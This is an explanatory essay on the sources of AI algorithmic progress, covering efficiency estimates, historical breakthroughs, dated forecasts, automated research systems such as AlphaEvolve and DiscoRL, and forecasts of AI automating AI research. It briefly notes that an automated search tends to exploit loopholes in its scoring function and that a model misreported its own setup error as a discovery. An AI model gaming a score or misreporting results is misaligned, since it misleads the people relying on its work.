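The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals that difficulty should score about 50%. They then assumed that

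*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is the number of calculations in its training, *k* is how much ability rises with computing, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The calculation goes like this:

1. Estimate *k* from families of models that a developer trained in several sizes with the same methods. Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168.
2. Work out *b* for the leading models over time. It rose by about 0.297 a year.
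3. Ask how much extra computing would have raised ability by the same amount. The answer is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much.

The figure is very uncertain because *k* comes from only three model families. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. If 6 is about right, methods have recently improved faster than the computation used to train notable models has grown, which is about 4.3-fold a year since 2010 according to Our World in Data.

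### Many small gains or a few large ones?

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes these gains largely to many small changes that add up, and much less to breakthroughs like the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer and replaced its improvements with older versions, one at a time. Most of the improvements had each reduced the computing needed by less than half. They also compared transformers with the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before 2017, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

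When the results are extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the switch to an early transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues worked out in 2022, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. The other improvements counted gave a factor of about 2.6, for a combined reduction of about 3,360 times.

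The first two changes account for 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply (ln 352 + ln 3.7 is about 7.2, out of a total of ln 3,360, or 8.1). However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the factor of 352 relies on a very long extrapolation. The total also leaves out better training data and everything since 2023.

Data may matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to make training about 44 times as efficient overall.

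| Study | Period | Scale in calculations | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | that of leading models | – | about 6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 10²² (extrapolated) | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 10¹⁹ | 44 | 1.9 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Gundlach and colleagues measured progress from a 2012 network, so their estimate includes the gain from the transformer. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Over a decade, one large change can contribute more than all the small ones combined, but small changes account for most of the progress between large ones.

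The choice of starting point can even make progress appear where there is none. Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, developers who only buy more computing power each year will see their efficiency rise by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

These measures also understate some breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning training improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computing would. At a sixfold gain per year, that is only about 15 months of ordinary progress. But an average over many benchmarks gives little weight to the hardest problems, which earlier models couldn't solve at any affordable scale.

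### Does a breakthrough need a large company?

Several past breakthroughs in AI came from university groups, including AlexNet and attention. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley developed diffusion, the method behind most image generators, between 2015 and 2020. Albert Gu and Tri Dao were at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton when they published Mamba.

However, a small lab may not recognize a good idea when it has one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example about mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a network's weights for each token. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ calculations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A university that could afford only the smaller run might reasonably abandon the idea. Gundlach and colleagues add that some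 methods may make small models worse and large ones better.

New methods also take many experiments to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

By this formula, a university group with as many researchers as a company but a thousandth of the computing power would make progress about 4% as fast. That estimate is too low for a group that picks questions it can settle with small experiments, but it shows why many researchers have moved to companies.

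Anthropic's recent disclosures might seem to favor smaller labs. In December 2026, its chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss (the error in predicting text) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that set new records, and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. By comparison, Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra.

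The 10²⁶ FLOPs figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, another commenter there, points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also says that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that he thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

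Kaplan's data illustrate how much models can improve after pretraining. Three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measured loss on different text, and the tests behind the index used different settings, so small differences don't mean much.

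Anthropic is still a large lab, even if it trains a model with less computing. On an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed and rented for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ calculations would cost roughly $140 million. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that serves customers, but the rest pays for many experiments that never become a product.

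A university or a start-up can still have the idea for a breakthrough, but someone usually has to test it at a scale that few can afford. In 2012 that test took $1,000 of graphics cards, and by 2024 it took a base model that cost millions. LeCun, Sutskever and David Silver have each left a large company to pursue a different approach at a start-up, and LeCun has raised about a billion dollars for his.

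### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton described a pattern in the history of AI research on chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a more general method that keeps improving with more computing does much better. The lesson is bitter because it makes years of careful work on each problem seem unnecessary.

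AlexNet fits Sutton's lesson well, since it learned the visual patterns that earlier programmers had designed by hand. Reasoning models fit too, because they learn by trial and error which steps help. But the lesson is easier to apply in hindsight. Evolutionary algorithms are also general and can use unlimited computing, yet they have had no comparable success. AlexNet itself relied on convolution, a human assumption about images. The 12-fold gain from better data also seems to come from human care in selecting it, although Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for larger models, as Sutton would expect.

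Sutton doesn't think the lesson necessarily favors language models. In 2025 he told Patel that they use an enormous amount of computing but also an enormous amount of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, gave a different explanation in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery". She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its time, whether or not it is the best idea. Engineers designed graphics cards for video games, but the cards happened to be good at the arithmetic neural networks need. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, other researchers trained a network of similar size on a few machines with graphics cards.

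The transformer benefited in the same way, because an LSTM has to process tokens in order, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle. Spiking networks may be losing the hardware lottery now, since they gain little from ordinary chips. If Hooker is right, the next breakthrough could be an already published idea that runs badly on current hardware. Her argument is hard to test, because nobody knows how well the losing ideas would have done on chips designed for them.

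Her argument also limits Sutton's, because over the past decade computing has become cheap mainly for methods that do the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers. A general method that needs a different kind of computation won't benefit as much.

### What researchers expected

In the 2020 interview, Hinton said that deep learning would "be able to do everything", but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" and a massive increase in scale. He gave the transformer as an example of such a breakthrough. He particularly wanted new ways to get networks to reason. These arrived four years later, and they were still a form of deep learning. So far this looks like a very good forecast, although he gave no dates.

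Many researchers were more doubtful about scale. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. It's hard to judge whether they were right, because reasoning training could count as a current approach or a new one. For those who meant that larger pretraining runs wouldn't be enough, o3 and GPT-4.5 are good evidence.

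*Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) includes some opinions that are easier to check. Melanie Mitchell named abstract reasoning as one of the biggest problems to work on, and said that no AI system came close to people on Chollet's puzzles. A year later, o3 solved most of them. Cho, who had helped introduce attention, complained that researchers concentrated on problems whose answers are easy to verify. AI has since had its greatest successes on problems of that kind, and the ones he wanted people to study are still among those it handles worst.

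Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in a December 2025 interview that the company put about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and he bet that general intelligence would need both. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and their colleagues say they think human-level AI may come within the next decade or less. They treat a new paradigm as one of four possible routes from there to superintelligence, along with more scaling, large groups of AI agents and AI that improves itself.

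### Forecasts with dates

Kahneman refused to make forecasts about AI, but others have made forecasts that we can check. On January 1, 2018, Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* still lists his prediction unchanged.

Brooks thinks his prediction of a next big thing in AI has come true. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts large language models as that next big thing and dates their general acceptance to 2023. He had also said that someone had probably already written the key paper, and the transformer paper was six months old at the time. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models.

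The timing was excellent, but language models are deep learning, so they aren't "beyond" it in the ordinary sense. Read strictly, the prediction is still unfulfilled and has at most a year left. Brooks also didn't recognize language models as the next big thing when they arrived. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) quotes him writing in January 2023 that they might find a niche but that "their novelty will wear off". He has since predicted that academics will get promising results from networks with quite different units, but that no clear winner will emerge by 2036.

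In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027. The prediction looks likely to hold for 2026 by ARC Prize's definition, since the foundation declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI. The prediction for 2027 remains open for another year.

Jonathan Frankle, then at the start-up MosaicML, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on January 1, 2027. Rush posted the code for the bet's website in March 2022 as *transformers-bet*, under the username srush (2022).

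Frankle will almost certainly win if "Transformer-like" includes mixed designs. Outside forecasters have favored him. Traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which copies the wager, put his chance at 64% in April 2026. On a similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), the forecast was 98% in October 2025, but only 19 people had taken part. One Manifold trader stopped betting against the transformer because researchers seemed to be abandoning the search for new designs in favor of better reinforcement learning.

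The wording could still cause an argument. Some leading open models already use ordinary attention in only a minority of their layers, and the companies with the strongest models don't publish their designs. Rush's best remaining hope is probably that one of these companies has already replaced most of its attention layers and will disclose this by New Year's Day.

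## AI systems that look for new AI methods

People came up with the ideas behind AlexNet, the transformer and o1, and used computers to test them. Programs now generate some new ideas as well. If they become good enough at this, an AI system could produce the next breakthrough.

### Searching for better programs

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It pairs language models, which suggest changes to a program, with software that measures whether each change helped. The loop, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, goes roughly like this:

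1. A person writes instructions and supplies a first version of the program, along with an evaluator that can score any other version.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed programs and scores them.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

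AlphaEvolve keeps a varied collection of programs, for example by letting separate groups evolve side by side, because a program with a lower score may lead to a better one. Suppose one program scores 74, and another that works quite differently scores 70 but could reach 90 after a few more changes. A search that kept only the highest-scoring program would discard the second one and never find the better version.

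Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, Google's language model. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The two figures imply that the operation took up about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. The system also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

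These gains are worth a lot of money to Google, but they are small compared with the estimated sixfold yearly improvement in training methods. Cutting the cost of training to a sixth would take about 180 separate savings of 1%.

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results were more surprising. Multiplying two 2 by 2 grids of numbers takes 8 multiplications by the textbook method, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7. Two 4 by 4 grids can be multiplied by splitting each into four 2 by 2 blocks and using Strassen's method on both levels, which takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

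A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers.

The user usually supplies the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes, and writing a good one can be the hard part. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Such a long search is likely to find any loopholes in the score, so people have to keep closing them.

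### A learning rule that nobody wrote

AlphaEvolve edits code that people can read. Another Google DeepMind project, DiscoRL, looked for something more basic, the rule by which an agent learns.

In reinforcement learning, an update rule decides how an agent's weights should change after it has acted and received a reward. People designed the usual rules by trial and error. Many of those rules train the agent to predict something useful, such as its future reward. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network called the meta-network. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards, and its output defines the error that the agent should reduce. The agents also make extra predictions that start with no meaning at all, which leaves the meta-network free to find a use for them. The search works like this:

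1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first rule is a random one.
2. A large population of agents learns by this rule, each in its own game.
3. The program measures how well the agents do, and works out how changing each of the meta-network's weights would have affected their performance.
4. It adjusts those weights slightly, and the agents go on learning by the new rule.
5. When the search ends, the researchers freeze the rule and use it to train new agents in games that played no part in the search.

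The third step is unusual because it follows a slope calculated through the agent's learning process. For example, suppose an agent has a single weight, *w*, which starts at 0, and its error is (*w* − 5)². If the rule only sets the step size, *η*, one step of training moves *w* to 10*η*, and the error becomes (10*η* − 5)². With *η* at 0.1, *w* is 1 and the error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to *η* is 2 × (1 − 5) × 10 = −80, so a larger step would have reduced the error more. Raising *η* to 0.14 lowers the error to 12.96. DiscoRL adjusts all the weights of the meta-network in the same way, over many steps of learning.

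One version of the rule, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it on two other collections of games, then added those to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games. They report that the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing rules on a range of tests. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), Disco103 matches or beats rules designed by people on Atari, on the Procgen collection and on a survival game called Crafter. The paper also describes a harder setting, in which a teammate is learning at the same time, so every change in one agent alters what the other experiences.

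The extra predictions came to anticipate events such as large rewards, and how uncertain the agent would be about its later choices. The designers don't seem to have built this into the rule.

The approach also improves with scale. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) presented an earlier rule, found using only toy problems, that transferred to Atari well enough to be interesting. The 2025 project used far more demanding games, and its rules got better as the number and variety of games grew. *GREMLIN* (2026) puts the experience used in the search for Disco57 at about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in all, which is about 72 years of play at 15 decisions a second.

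People still chose the games, the meta-network's inputs and the measure of success. Like AlphaEvolve, DiscoRL worked where a computer could calculate the score.

### Faster engineering or new ideas?

Companies also use their general models for research. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was finally the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. OpenAI had aimed to have such an intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028, so by Pachocki's account it met the first target.

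"Intern" seems about right, since an intern can do a lot of useful work on a project someone else has chosen. In Epoch AI's October tests, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgment. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could run.

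The automated research experiments described earlier show a similar split. Agents beat experienced researchers when their work was scored on public benchmarks, but made much less progress when Owen and Bye had them look for a new training method.

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a 100-hour project consists of 40 hours of coding, 40 hours of waiting for experiments and 20 hours of deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 64 hours, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave 60 hours. To speed up research much more, AI would have to reduce the number of experiments by choosing better ones, which takes ideas and judgment.

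### Can AI have an original idea?

In Epoch's November tests, models given research tasks reused existing ideas, which suggests that AI systems mostly don't come up with new ones. The best evidence to the contrary is an October result in theoretical computer science, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026).

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The method students learn takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps. After decades without any real improvement, many researchers assumed these exponents couldn't be lowered. Anthropic's Claude discovered an algorithm that lowers both, and the paper gives exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

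The new algorithm is useless in practice, at least for now. For a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only 1.6% less than *n*², and the algorithm's hidden constants are enormous. Even ignoring the constants, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the algorithm took half as many steps. The result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems had no faster solution either. Many of those problems now have faster algorithms, including one used to compare the structures of RNA molecules.

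Earlier researchers had shown that both problems reduce to a question about multiplying grids of numbers. Multiplying a tall, thin grid with *N* rows and *D* columns by a wide, short one with *D* rows and *N* columns gives a grid with *N*² entries, but only some are wanted. If *D* is 100 and one entry in ten is wanted, computing the wanted entries one at a time takes about 10*N*² steps. Computing the whole product by the best methods takes slightly more than *N*². Again ignoring constants and assuming *N* is huge, the new algorithm needs about 0.75*N*² steps, fewer than the number of entries in the product.

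It does this by modifying a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks a product into a branching tree of smaller ones. The new version skips every branch that leads only to unwanted entries. This saves enough because Coppersmith's method uses an identity, found by Arnold Schönhage in 1981, that lets many of the wanted entries share branches. It wouldn't save enough with most methods of this kind. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. They later simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, and Claude verified the paper's main results in Lean.

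In one sense, Claude also reused existing ideas, since the main ones were more than 40 years old, but two leading experts had been looking in the same area and had missed this combination. Much of what people call originality in mathematics comes from reworking existing ideas in this way. The transformer did too, since it kept attention and dropped the recurrent network around it. If such work counts as a breakthrough when people do it, it should also count as one when a model does.

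The conflict with Epoch's finding is smaller than it looks. 3SUM came with a precise question and a way to check the answer, while Epoch's research tasks left both partly to the model. Epoch also judged each model on a single attempt, whereas published theorems are selected successes. OpenAI's model produced results on fewer than one in ten of the problems it tried in October. So AI can clearly find new ideas when the question is precise and failed attempts do little harm, but the evidence that it can choose the question is much weaker.

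### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe a possible deeper limit, the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Language models learn mostly from text, in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause, so the models may be very good at combining those concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't form new concepts, because something has to experience the world and connect it to symbols.

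Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, all of it limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That seems right, but no person in 1650 could have done it either. It took generations of people and many experiments, so the thought experiment doesn't show whether the limit is specific to AI or applies to anyone who thinks without experimenting. DiscoRL also seems to count against the strong form of the hypothesis, because its extra predictions started without meaning and acquired it through experience, with no human text involved. Lerchner could reply that predicting large rewards in a video game is far from having a concept like force.

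Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the barrier will hold. Large groups of AI systems might far exceed human ability even if no single system forms new concepts, and learning through interaction might remove the barrier. But a new concept in physics still has to pass experimental tests, which can go only as fast as the physical processes involved.

Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, 2026).

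The choice of year makes the test much fairer than the thought experiment. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. But nobody had yet proposed that gravity is the curvature of space and time, or found the equations for it. A system that passed would have made one of the great advances in physics, but mostly from existing concepts, so a defender of the abstraction barrier might not be convinced.

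A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and the system might fail for lack of data. The system could also succeed because a single modern preface in a scanned book revealed the answer, or because the question asked for a theory of gravity that explains Mercury's orbit, which shows the system where to look.

A cutoff in early 2017 might be more useful for Kahneman's question. Researchers could ask the system for a better way to translate text, build whatever it proposed and compare the result with the transformer.

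### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", expects AI to take over this work very soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

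Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. If AI speeds up research that produces better AI, progress could accelerate without any single dramatic discovery.

Such an estimate is hard to make because computing power has been growing at the same time. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to that growth. By Greenblatt's formula, which combines research labor with computing for experiments, a laboratory that quadrupled its computing would progress about 1.9 times as fast with no help from AI. It would progress about 3.5 times as fast if AI did the work of ten times as many researchers and computing stayed the same.

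The cost of experiments could limit an automated search even more. At a rental price of about $140 million for 10²⁶ calculations, a training run of 10²⁰ calculations costs about $140 and one of 10²³ costs about $140,000. Testing 10,000 ideas would therefore cost about $1.4 million at the smaller scale and $1.4 billion at the larger one. The cheaper search might also discard ideas that help only in large models.

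Research may get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they note that a company could multiply the copies of an artificial researcher by 20 within hours or weeks, while training people takes years. The extra copies would help only with the thinking, since they would still have to wait for their experiments.

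The ability to judge research results may be the hardest bottleneck to measure. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall, or make systems worse, without reliable ways to evaluate the results. Astra's pilot study for Epoch is a small example, because the model mistook its own setup error for a discovery. A person caught the mistake, but in a fully automated laboratory it might have influenced the design of the next model.

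Hong found that no model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task in November, so the forecast requires a big improvement in about a year. Anson Ho, who ran Epoch's first such test in February, expected AI to be able to do his own tasks by the end of the decade. But the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months, so slow progress on a task so far isn't strong evidence that progress will be slow next year. The AI Futures Project's date seems too early if AI research depends mostly on choosing questions and interpreting odd results, but quite possible if most of the research can be turned into problems with a score.
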